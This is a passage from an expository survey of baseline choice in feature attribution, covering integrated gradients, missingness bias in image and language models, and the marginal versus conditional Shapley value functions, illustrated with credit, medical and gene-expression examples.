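Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, include the baseline in the definition of the attribution. They explain the outputs of neural operators, networks that take a whole function as input, such as the temperature at every point along a rod. The baseline is therefore also a function, and the attributions divide up the change in the output at a chosen point when the actual function replaces the baseline. They mention zero as a possible baseline "if applicable".

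That condition matters for the rod because zero degrees Celsius is as arbitrary a starting point as zero on the lender's income scale. An engineer who asks why the middle of the rod is warmer than the room needs a baseline in which the whole rod is at room temperature.

OperatorSHAP trains a second network to produce attributions quickly. Stiller and colleagues found that its results were consistent with those of established Shapley methods and that it worked on grids of different sizes without retraining. But the second network learns from outputs calculated with a particular baseline, so unless the baseline is one of its inputs, it would need retraining for each new baseline. This makes it harder to let each user ask a different question.

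### Users without a contrast, and lenders with a convenient one

Many people who want an explanation have no particular comparison in mind. A rejected loan applicant may simply ask "why?" One reply is that the question still implies a contrast, because people compare a surprising outcome with whatever they consider normal. This helps only if the lender knows what the applicant considers normal. If all her friends got loans, she may be comparing herself with them, while the loan officer is thinking of all the lender's customers. Merrick and Taly accept that the right references can differ between the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it.

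Their clustering method is a more practical reply. For the person without capital gains, they computed attributions against individual members of the dataset and grouped the comparisons that gave similar results. Of the references, 55 per cent resembled this person and produced almost no attributions. Another 4 per cent were people whom the model considered almost certain to earn over $50,000, and against them capital gains received an attribution of −0.70. For a group of 2 per cent, education was the main factor, at −0.47. A program could show these groups to users and let them pick the comparison they care about. Someone still has to set the number of groups, and users who want a single answer have to choose among five.

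A second worry is that whoever picks the contrast can pick one that makes them look good. Suppose the lender also deducts 3 points from everyone who lives in a certain district. If it compares a rejected resident only with successful applicants from the same district, the district gets an attribution of zero, because she and the references all live there. If it compares her with all successful applicants, a fifth of whom live there, the district gets −2.4. The lender can describe either comparison truthfully, and comparing her with her neighbours may sound fairer.

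Merrick and Taly's rule that the recipient chooses the references would take this power away from the lender, but an applicant who doesn't know that the district matters has no reason to ask for the comparison that would reveal it. A regulator could instead fix the question in advance, for example by requiring a comparison with all applicants who scored no more than one point above the pass mark. The same rule could still apply after the lender retrains the model, although it would cover different applicants. Defenders of the view can rightly point out that every approach leaves someone a choice, whether between a black image and a white one or between customer files, but that is a reason for someone other than the lender to make the choice.

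### One question, thousands of baselines

Even an agreed question can leave many possible baselines. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records from a known formula for the risk of default. They trained a model on the records, rejected the riskiest 20 per cent of applicants and explained the rejections by comparison with people who had only just passed. Each of the five simulations had more than 2,000 such people. For each rejected applicant, the researchers first compared against 50 of these people drawn at random, and then against the 50 most similar to the applicant according to the model's decision trees.

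Both sets of references fit the question "why did I fail when others just passed?", but switching between them changed the main reason for rejection for 32 per cent of applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same references, changed it for only about 7 per cent. The choice of which near-passing applicants to use as references mattered much more than the model's errors.

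The table shows an applicant who had one seriously overdue account and was using 53 per cent of her credit limit. Sudjianto and Burakov picked her because her explanation changed more than most. Positive numbers mean a higher estimated risk than that of the references.

| | 50 random near-passing applicants | 50 most similar near-passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| References with late payments | 54% | 100% |
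| Average share of credit limit used | 53% | 27% |
| Attribution to late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Attribution to use of credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Total, including four other groups of features | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random references used as much of their credit as she did but had fewer late payments, so late payments explain the difference. The similar references all had late payments too, so most of the difference comes from how much credit she was using. The totals are almost identical.

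A defender of the view can reply that the question was too vague. "Why did I fail when others just passed?" and "why did I fail when people with payment records like mine just passed?" are different questions, and the applicant can say which one she means. This works for one feature, but few applicants could specify how similar the references should be on every item in a credit file. The lender could instead use everyone in the near-passing group and report how much the attributions vary. That removes the arbitrary selection but weights every member equally, and the jet masses in the particle search showed that weights can matter too.

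Sudjianto and Burakov treat the choice between the two groups as a matter of policy that the Shapley calculation can't settle. The applicant's question still rules out the blank form, the ideal customer and everyone else who failed, but it doesn't determine which of the 2,000 people who narrowly passed she should be compared with.

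## What a classifier does with inputs that look blank to people

Unlike the lender's customers who narrowly passed, a black image or a row of zeros may not resemble the inputs its model was trained on. The model's output for such an input can be far from neutral, as it was for the black image in Hentschel's digit test.

An input that looks blank to a person may not be blank to a model, for three reasons. The model may have learned that the blank value means something. The input may be so unlike the training data that training didn't determine the model's output for it. Or the input may be blank only under one way of storing the data.

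### Blanks with a learned meaning

To put numbers on the blood-sugar example from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of death from blood sugar alone, and outputs 0.9 at zero and 0.1 at a normal reading. With zero as the baseline, any method that satisfies completeness gives the normal reading an attribution of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

| Patient's reading | Risk | Attribution with zero as baseline | Attribution with a normal reading as baseline |
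|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Raised | 0.3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Dangerously high | 0.9 | 0 | +0.8 |

The −0.8 is correct, because the patient is much safer than somebody with no sugar in the blood. But a doctor who sees it will probably conclude that this patient's normal blood sugar is unusually protective. The attribution for the raised reading is more misleading, because it makes a warning sign look reassuring. The dangerously high reading gets no attribution, even though it is far from the baseline value, because both extremes are equally risky. The model is right to give a high risk at zero, so the error comes from assuming that zero means "no information about blood sugar".

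Alibi's *Integrated Gradients*, a documentation page for an explanation software library, gives a similar example with a classifier that decides whether a photograph shows day or night. With a black baseline, the dark pixels that suggest night get no credit. If the classifier gives "night" a probability of 0.99 for a black image and 0.97 for a street at night, the attributions add up to −0.02, even though the classifier is almost certain that the street photograph shows night. The street lamps may count against "night". The same baseline works well for a daytime photograph, because the attributions then show what makes the picture look like day rather than night. Users can get this baseline without choosing it, since Alibi fills in zeros when they don't supply one.

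### Blacked-out regions in photographs

Running the classifier on a black image is enough to show that it associates black with night. The output is harder to interpret when the input is unlike anything in the training data. This often happens with Shapley values, because computing them with a black baseline requires outputs for photographs in which some regions are black and the rest are unchanged.

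Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested how classifiers respond to such pictures. They took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and removed more and more square patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They compared two networks of similar size:

- ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and needs a complete grid of pixels. The researchers therefore painted the removed patches black.
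- ViT-S is a vision transformer, which turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. It can process any number of tokens, so the researchers simply dropped those of the removed patches.

When the researchers removed half of each picture at random, ResNet-50 assigned many of the pictures to a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's predictions stayed spread roughly evenly over the classes. ResNet-50 also changed its predictions quickly when the least noticeable regions were removed first, which suggests that the black patches left behind caused the changes, rather than the loss of content. After a quarter of the picture was removed, its new predictions were largely irrelevant to the photograph. The transformer's mistakes were more reasonable, such as calling a flatworm a sea slug.

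Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias. They point out that "crossword puzzle" is not a wholly unreasonable label for a picture covered in black squares. A network may assign an unfamiliar picture to whichever familiar class the mask resembles, so it is hard to tell whether a prediction changed because the input was unfamiliar or because the mask looked like something the network had learned.

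Filling with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for each pixel gave similar results to filling with black. Blurring reduced the bias but didn't fully remove the content, since the researchers could still roughly recognise the subjects of completely blurred pictures.

The main comparison changes both the network and the way of removing patches. When the researchers painted patches black for the transformer too, it still did much better than ResNet-50, though not as well as with dropped tokens. So how close a black patch is to blank can depend on the network.

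The bias also affected explanations. LIME, an attribution method, removes random sets of regions and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different plain colours filling the removed regions. For ResNet-50, the regions ranked most important under two different colours overlapped only slightly more than random selections would. The transformer's explanations agree automatically when tokens are dropped, because there is no colour to choose, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

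Integrated gradients with a black baseline darkens the whole photograph evenly instead of adding black squares, and a network may respond differently to the two changes. These results are therefore better evidence against using black baselines with LIME and Shapley values than with integrated gradients.

Newer models can also have missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) studied it in a vision transformer for medical images, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical questions, and XGBoost, a decision-tree program, on tables of patient data. In one example, the transformer correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor" but switched to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour was still visible.

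They measure the bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class with and without masking:

Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class i, and qᵢ is the share of masked inputs. If a model finds tumours in half of the complete scans but in only a tenth of the masked ones, the bias is 0.37. If the shares stay the same, it is zero. This measure can be unfair when most of the input is masked. A sensible model that sees nothing can only predict the most common class every time, and with two nearly equal classes that gives it a bias of about 0.69.

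### Whether masking removes what the model uses

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, argue that it doesn't matter whether a masked input looks natural. For them, masking a feature should remove every effect that depends on it and add no new ones. They check this by splitting the model's output into the effects of combinations of features. The effect of a combination S is

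U(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

with the sum running over all sets T contained in S. This is what the combination contributes beyond its smaller parts.

In one of their examples, the model is f = (p − 2)(q − 3) and the input is p = 3, q = 4, so the output is 1. With the baseline (2, 3), changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0. The whole output is a joint effect of p and q, so each gets a Shapley value of ½. With the baseline (1, 1), the output starts at 2 and falls to −2 if only p changes, or to −1 if only q changes. The effects are −4 for p, −3 for q and +6 for the two together. Splitting the joint effect equally gives Shapley values of −1 for p and 0 for q.

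The second set of values, −1 and 0, correctly divides the fall from 2 to 1. Ren and colleagues call it incorrect because it takes more effects to describe the same function. Preferring the baseline with the simplest description is therefore another definition of neutrality, and someone who wants to know about that fall has no reason to accept it.

To compare baselines on real images, the researchers divided 20 handwritten digits and 20 small colour photographs into grids and masked random cells. They added up the sizes of the effects in the masked images, subtracted the total for white noise and divided the result by the total for the original images. A lower ratio means masking removed more old effects or added fewer new ones.

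| Filling for masked cells | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average image | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred copy | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values that fit the visible cells | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Values learned by Ren and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Filling with zeros did worst on the digits, even though the digits naturally have a black background. One possible reason is that black cells can turn one digit into another, for example by covering the left side of an 8. The average image was the best of the standard fillings for digits and the worst for photographs, so people can't judge how well a filling will work by looking at it. The low ratios for the learned values are weaker evidence because Ren and colleagues chose those values to keep the effects of small combinations low, which also lowers the ratio. They also used only 40 images.

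### Blanks that depend on the encoding

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed that an attribution can change when neither the picture nor the prediction does. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so black became −1 and white became 0, and made a second network for these shifted inputs.

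The second network has the same weights, but its first layer uses different constants to cancel the shift. Suppose a unit in that layer multiplies a pixel by 2 and adds a constant of 0.5. A pixel of 0.8 gives 2.1. In the shifted version the pixel is −0.2, and raising the constant to 2.5 gives 2.1 again. The rest of the two networks is identical, so they always make the same predictions and have the same gradients.

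Integrated gradients produced different maps for the two networks when the baseline was an array of zeros, which represents a black image for the first network and a white one for the second. When Kindermans and colleagues instead used the lowest pixel value in each dataset, the baseline was black for both networks and the maps matched.

They then added a checkerboard pattern to every picture and adjusted the network in the same way. This time both baselines failed, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps. For the method that multiplies the gradient by the input, they designed a shift to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the map of a digit.

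A defender of integrated gradients can reply that the researchers changed the pictures but not the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi require the baseline to be converted along with the input, and adding the checkerboard to the black image too would restore the original attributions. The experiment therefore shows that the baseline has to be a particular picture, which engineers convert whenever they change the encoding, rather than a fixed array of numbers, and it is not an objection to using a black image.

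*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) still uses a fixed array as the baseline for layer conductance, an attribution method. It replaces every token ID in the text with 0. ID 0 is the first entry in the model's vocabulary, which could be a punctuation mark or a marker for unknown words, depending on the model.

### Padding, masks and zero vectors in language models

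Language models represent each token as a vector called an embedding, and the usual blank baselines replace these embeddings. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four of these baselines for the language model RoBERTa: zeros, the mask token, the padding token and the average embedding.

The mask token most plausibly means "unknown" in models that learn by filling in hidden words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it as the baseline for a diffusion language model, which trains on texts with masks in any position. The paper argues that models such as Llama, which learn to predict the next token, have no equivalent because their training doesn't teach them to treat zeros or padding as missing information. It also claims that its model trained on the states along the path from the mask to the actual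 word, but this seems certain only for the two ends, since a blend of a mask and a word is not a token.

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) examined the path from zero embeddings in Llama 3.2. They tried to explain why the model predicted "liberal" for a person in a sentence that mentioned Columbia. The plain gradient pointed to "Columbia", but integrated gradients gave disproportionate credit to the first tokens. Near the zero end of the path, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest positions, whatever the words there meant. The researchers attribute this to the attention sink, a tendency of transformers to give the first tokens heavy weight. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often ranked highest.

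This example is a single sentence, and their larger tests gave mixed results. They replaced the highest-ranked tokens with padding and measured how much the prediction worsened. For the Llama model with 3 billion parameters, integrated gradients scored 0.77 on one dataset, compared with 1.32 for the gradient multiplied by the input. For the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, the two methods scored almost the same. Both methods measure each embedding's distance from zero, but only integrated gradients also uses gradients computed near zero. The gap for Llama therefore fits Liu and colleagues' explanation, but the other models show no such harm.

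One likely cause of the large gradients is that many language models rescale each token's vector to a standard length before processing it. When the vector is near zero, a tiny change to it can completely change the rescaled version. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) describes a related problem in training. Replacing some tokens with zero vectors often made the gradients grow until training broke down, and using the average embedding instead stopped this.

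Zero embeddings can still give useful attributions. *GrAInS* (2025) found that integrated gradients with a masked or zero embedding as the baseline were the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried, for both language models and models that also take images. But it didn't compare baselines, so it doesn't show that these embeddings are neutral.

Researchers can also measure the effect of the blank and subtract it. *XU-RS* (2026) sets the embedding of the highest-ranked token to zero, records how much the output changes, and subtracts the average change caused by zeroing 20 randomly drawn tokens. If zeroing the top token changes the output by 0.30 and zeroing the random ones changes it by 0.12 on average, the difference of 0.18 is better evidence of the top token's importance than the 0.30. The correction is approximate because a zero may have a larger effect in some positions than in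 others.

Attribution for a model that takes both text and images needs a blank version of each. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) replaces the user's text with padding and the picture with a black image, then calculates how much of the total attribution goes to each input. If the padding is closer to blank for the model than the black image is, the shares can shift even when text and picture matter equally.

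The same problem arises inside networks, where researchers switch off a component by replacing its output, called an activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Suppose a component's output is 11 for plural nouns and 9 for singular ones. Replacing it with its mean of 10 removes the information about number, while replacing it with zero also removes the constant 10, which later layers may rely on. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) draws the same distinction. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that the losses in accuracy from zeros and from means were almost perfectly correlated in five language models whose mean activations were close to zero. In GPT-2, whose means often aren't close to zero, the correlation was 0.541. Another option is resampling, which inserts the activation from a different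 input. When *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components it had identified as important for a prediction and replaced the rest, the prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases with zeros and 3 per cent with resampled values. The higher figure doesn't show that zeros are better, because they also delete components that work against the prediction. *Interpretability*, a post about integrated gradients between layers by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considers both zeros and means and finds no principled way to choose between them.

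### Training models to accept missing inputs

A defender of blank baselines can reply that these failures come from the training rather than the blanks, since a model can learn to handle incomplete inputs if engineers include them in the training data. Jain and colleagues retrained both of their networks on pictures with half the patches removed at random. ResNet-50 then kept its original predictions much longer as patches disappeared. Removing the regions that LIME ranked highest also changed ResNet-50's predictions faster than removing random ones, which it had not done before retraining. The transformer with dropped tokens hardly changed, because it could already handle missing patches.

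Retraining, however, produces a different model. If a hospital makes its decisions with the original network and computes attributions from the retrained one, the attributions describe a network that made none of those decisions. Jain and colleagues themselves warn that findings about the retrained model may not hold for the original. The hospital can avoid the problem by using the retrained network for future decisions, but that doesn't explain the decisions it already made with the original.

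Sridhar and colleagues leave the original model unchanged and correct its output. They replace the logits z with Wz + b, and choose W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the complete input as closely as possible. With two classes, this means fitting only six numbers. In many of their tests, the correction reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did, so they describe the bias as often superficial. But the attributions explain the corrected model, not the original. For the best results, they fit a separate correction for each level of masking. Adding a feature can then change which correction is applied, and part of the feature's attribution may come from that change.

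Built-in support for missing values doesn't guarantee less bias either. On two medical datasets, Sridhar and colleagues found that XGBoost's own handling of missing values led to more bias than filling the gaps with averages. One possible reason is that XGBoost sends missing values down a default branch at each split, and it can't learn which branch to use if the training data have no missing values.

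Even when training data contain missing values, what the model learns from them depends on why they are missing. Suppose the hospital retrains its blood-sugar model with a special code for "no reading", and the average risk is 0.15. If engineers hide readings at random, the best output for the code is 0.15, and a normal reading with a risk of 0.1 gets an attribution of −0.05, which is much more sensible than −0.8. But if the code appears only where doctors saw no need for a test, those patients are probably healthier than average. If the model then learns to output a risk of 0.05 for the code, the same normal reading gets +0.05 and appears to be a danger sign.

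Hiding readings at random avoids this, but it also trains the model to estimate hidden features from visible ones. If a patient's blood sugar is hidden, a larger version of the model may rely on an insulin prescription instead. The prescription can then receive credit even if the original model never used it.

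## Faithful to the model or to the data: credit for features the model ignores

Researchers disagree about whether a feature like the insulin prescription should get credit. Changing the prescription can't change the original model's output, but someone who knows about the prescription can guess that the patient's blood sugar is high, and therefore that the predicted risk is high. Whether the prescription gets credit depends on how the value function fills in missing features.

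Unlike the marginal value function, the conditional value function, also called observational, fills the gaps only with values that occur together with the present ones:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

X is a random case from the data and E is an average. The condition after the bar restricts the average to cases that match the explained input x on every feature in S. To find the output when only the applicant's income of 4 is known, the lender would keep the customers who have that income, run the model on their complete forms and average the scores. With the marginal value function, it would keep all its customers and overwrite their incomes with 4. If income and debts are independent, customers with an income of 4 have the same debts as everyone else on average, so both methods give the same answer. Sarpong and Commey note that the two value functions generally give different Shapley values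 when features are dependent.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the difference with a model that has two inputs but returns only the first, so f = x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 or 1 equally often. The values of v for the input (1, 1) are as follows.

| Features present | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
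| None | ½ | ½ |
| Only x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Only x₂ | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where x₂ is present alone. The marginal calculation draws x₁ from all the data and gets an average of ½. The conditional calculation uses only cases with x₂ = 1, where x₁ is always 1, so it gets 1. The marginal attributions are therefore ½ for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In the conditional calculation, whichever feature comes first raises v by ½ and the other adds nothing, so each gets ¼ when averaged over the two orders. Both pairs add up to ½, which is the output (1) minus the average output (½), so both satisfy completeness, which therefore can't be used to choose between them.

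### The case for the model

Sundararajan and Najmi think it is obvious that a feature the model ignores should get no credit. Their Dummy axiom requires an attribution of zero for any feature that never changes the model's output, whatever values the other features take. The marginal value function satisfies this axiom, but the conditional one doesn't.

This does not violate the Shapley value's guarantee that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing, because that guarantee applies to contributions to v, not to the model. In the example, adding x₂ to an empty set raises the conditional v from ½ to 1, so x₂ contributes to v even though f ignores it.

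A feature that the model ignores can receive a lot of credit. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model squares a feature y and ignores a feature x. Nearly all cases have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, but in one rare case both are 5. The output for that case is 25, about 22.5 above the average, and the conditional attributions give x and y 11.25 each. They also trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement), but the conditional attributions also gave credit to the other seven.

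They worry mainly about fairness audits. Even if engineers obey a rule that bans a feature from a model, a conditional explanation may give that feature a substantial attribution, and the auditor may conclude that the engineers broke the rule.

Janzing and colleagues reach the same conclusion from an argument about causes. They distinguish a patient's actual characteristics from the numbers somebody enters into the computer. The characteristics may influence one another in complicated ways, but the numbers don't, because one can type in a different blood sugar without altering the prescription field. Those numbers are the causes of the output, whatever causes what in the patient's body. To measure the effect of some inputs, one should therefore set them to the chosen values and leave the rest as they usually are:

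E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Y is the model's output. The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the inputs in S rather than observing them. The right-hand side is the marginal value function, which many writers therefore call interventional.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation correct and the definition wrong, and they wanted to stop other researchers from "improving" the software by estimating conditional averages more accurately. Their view has largely prevailed in practice. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used implementations such as TreeSHAP, the version for decision trees, use marginal averages by default.

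Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, adds that the conditional value function treats correlation as causation. If x₁ caused x₂, one could add x₁ first and give it the whole ½. If x₂ caused x₁, x₂ would get the ½. The conditional attributions of ¼ and ¼ average these two cases, which can't both be true, and neither is true if the features merely share a cause. But a Shapley value for two features always averages over the two orders, so the averaging alone is weak evidence for Rozenfeld's claim. The objection applies to reading the ¼ as the effect of changing x₂, but not to reading it as a measure of how much x₂ reveals about the output.

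### The case for the data

Defenders of the conditional value function want to measure a model's dependence on the information in a feature. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which mainly uses conditional values, contrasts this with the model's "algebraic dependence" on the feature itself. In Janzing and colleagues' data, x₁ and x₂ carry the same information, and the model uses one rather than the other by an accident of training.

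Each model in the table would have done equally well, because it returns the same output as f = x₁ for every case in the data.

| Model | Marginal credit to x₁, x₂ | Conditional credit to x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | ½, 0 | ¼, ¼ |
| x₂ | 0, ½ | ¼, ¼ |
| ½x₁ + ½x₂ | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ |
| 101x₁ − 100x₂ | 50½, −50 | ¼, ¼ |

A scientist who wants to learn about the data has no reason to prefer one of these models, so an explanation that changes from row to row is of little use to her. In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that if two models give nearly the same outputs on the data, their conditional attributions are nearly the same too, but their marginal attributions can differ without limit when features are dependent. The researchers, who worked at the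 credit company Discover Financial Services, see this as a practical problem for firms that retrain their models regularly, because a customer's explanation could change completely after retraining even if her score hardly moved.

Supporters of the marginal value function can answer that the models in the table are different. If x₁ and x₂ ever differed, as in the input (1, 0), the first model would return 1 and the last would return 101. An engineer would want to know this before relying on the last model, and the conditional attributions don't show it. Miroshnikov and colleagues suggest choosing the value function to fit the purpose, since conditional values may suit science and marginal values are for cases where somebody has to explain the model.

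Fairness audits also provide an argument for conditional values. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* calls the disagreement the "indirect influence" debate and cites Adler and colleagues (2018), who want an audit to detect features that influence a decision through a proxy. The classic case is redlining, in which lenders disadvantage ethnic groups by treating the districts where they live differently. On this view, credit for a feature that the model doesn't read can correctly reveal its indirect influence.

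Suppose half of the lender's applicants live in the penalised district, half belong to an ethnic minority, and 90 per cent of minority applicants live in the district. One model deducts 3 points for living in the district and does not use ethnicity. Another deducts 1.8 points for living in the district and 1.2 for belonging to the minority. Both deduct 3 points from a minority applicant who lives in the district, 1.5 more than their average deduction.

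| Model | Marginal credit to district, ethnicity | Conditional credit to district, ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the district | −1.5, 0 | −0.9, −0.6 |
| Reads both | −0.9, −0.6 | −0.78, −0.72 |

The conditional attribution of −0.6 correctly reflects that the district penalty falls mostly on the minority, while the marginal attribution of zero does not. But an auditor who sees only conditional attributions can hardly tell the two models apart, since −0.6 and −0.72 are so close. The marginal attributions clearly distinguish them. To find both proxies and direct discrimination, an auditor needs either both calculations or the marginal attributions plus a simple check of who lives in the district.

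### How credit spreads between correlated features

Most correlations are weaker than in Janzing and colleagues' example, where the features are identical. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) studies intermediate cases with the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ and the input (1, 1, 1). The features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The marginal attributions are 1, 2 and 3 whatever the correlations, because each is a coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean.

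For the conditional attributions, suppose x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ and x₁ is independent of both. Somebody who knows only that x₂ is 1 expects x₃ to be ρ. Leaving out x₁, which always adds 1, the calculation is:

1. With neither feature known, v = 0.
2. With only x₂ known, v = 2 + 3ρ.
3. With only x₃ known, v = 3 + 2ρ.
4. With both known, v = 5.

If x₂ comes first, it adds 2 + 3ρ, and if it comes after x₃, it adds 5 − (3 + 2ρ) = 2 − 2ρ. The average is 2 + ρ/2. The same steps give 3 − ρ/2 for x₃.

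| Correlation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 between x₂ and x₃ | 1 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 0.99 between x₂ and x₃ | 1 | 2.495 | 2.505 |
| 0.9 between every pair | 1.92 | 2.00 | 2.08 |

At a correlation of 0.99, the attributions hardly show that one coefficient is 50% larger than the other. In the last row, x₁ gets almost as much credit as x₃, whose coefficient is three times as large.

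Correlation makes the attributions more equal here because all the features have the same value. If the input is (1, 1, −1) and the correlation between x₂ and x₃ is 0.5, it instead moves the attributions of those two features further apart, from 2 and −3 (marginal) to 3.25 and −4.25 (conditional). Because x₂ = 1 makes a high x₃ more likely, it raises the expected output, and x₂ gets extra credit for the increase. The actual value of x₃ is low, so the output falls short of that expectation, and x₃ gets a more negative attribution.

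### Three tests on real data

Chen and colleagues argue that the right value function depends on the purpose of the explanation. Explaining a particular model requires marginal attributions, which are "true to the model", while learning about the world through a model requires conditional attributions, which are "true to the data". They support this argument with three experiments.

In the first experiment, the researchers used health survey data on 25,535 people in the United States to predict who would die within five years. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. The marginal value function gave body mass index no credit. The conditional one gave it some, because it correlates with features the model uses, and those features got less credit. When the researchers left body mass index off the list of features to explain, the conditional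 attributions of the other four were close to the marginal ones. The conditional result therefore depends on which unused features someone lists.

The loan experiment tested whether explanations help borrowers. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on LendingClub data to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values. They then set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time, and tracked the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much faster when they followed the ranking from marginal Shapley values.

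The marginal ranking was almost certain to do best, because the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features. Moving one feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly that feature's marginal attribution, with the sign reversed, so resetting features in order of how much they raise the risk lowers it as fast as possible. The experiment confirms that marginal attributions predict what happens when somebody edits the model's inputs one by one. It doesn't show that a borrower could make those edits, or that paying off a debt would leave her credit score and other inputs unchanged.

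For the gene experiment, Chen and colleagues used gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and created an artificial drug response by summing the activity of those 40 and adding random noise. They therefore knew which genes determined the response, and the data kept the natural correlations between genes. They trained a Lasso model, a type of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions. At each position in the ranking, the genes listed so far included more of the 40 when ranked by conditional values than by marginal values.

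A likely reason is that Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. If it drops a gene that affects the response and keeps one that only correlates with it, the marginal value function assigns the causal gene no credit, while the conditional one assigns it some. The conditional function also credits genes that have no effect but correlate with one that does. The benefit outweighed the harm in this dataset, but the balance could differ in data where a few causal genes each correlate with many others.

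A scientist can also spread credit among correlated features without the conditional value function, by choosing a different model. Chen and colleagues trained an Elastic Net, a regression that tends to share weight among correlated features, on the same data. With marginal values, it found more of the causal genes than the Lasso model did, and it worked about as well as Lasso with conditional values. Fitting it took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. So the gene experiment is evidence that a search for causal genes should spread credit, but the model can do the spreading and the explanation can stay faithful to that model.

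Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on people, which none of these experiments did. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, they showed eight kinds of Shapley explanation to 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets. No kind reliably made participants' decisions more accurate than having no explanation. Conditional explanations raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58 per cent, while marginal explanations raised them by 11 per cent, which was within the margin of error. Participants found the explanations clearest when the software drew each missing feature separately, which ignores all correlations.

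The conditional explanations in this study were approximations that gave more weight to similar cases, so a more exact version might have done better. The participants had to decide which cases were risky, not find out which features a model uses or which genes matter, so the study doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' recommendations. But it gives the operator of a fraud system little reason to prefer conditional values.

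### What the conditional value function needs besides a model

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* calls the choice between the two value functions a "catch-22" because each has serious faults. The marginal one runs the model on combinations of features that may never occur. The conditional one requires a great deal of knowledge about the data, which the model doesn't contain. Each set of present features has its own conditional distribution, so d features require 2^d distributions, or 1,024 for ten features.

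Counting matching cases in the data rarely works. Suppose the lender records income to the cent, and no other customer has the applicant's exact income. Then v drops from the average score of 11 to her own score of 6 once her income is present. Her debts are unique too and have the same effect if they come first. Each feature therefore gets −2.5, whatever formula the lender uses. Sundararajan and Najmi note that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would make the conditional attributions of all ten features identical.

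The researchers also tried counting patients as a match if they were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each value. This reduced the problem, but the attributions changed with the width, and the researchers couldn't tell which width was right. The software package *shapr* (2025), built for conditional Shapley values, offers many other ways to estimate the distributions. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* points out that the package doesn't supply confidence intervals with established guarantees, and aims to provide them for importance measured over a whole population.

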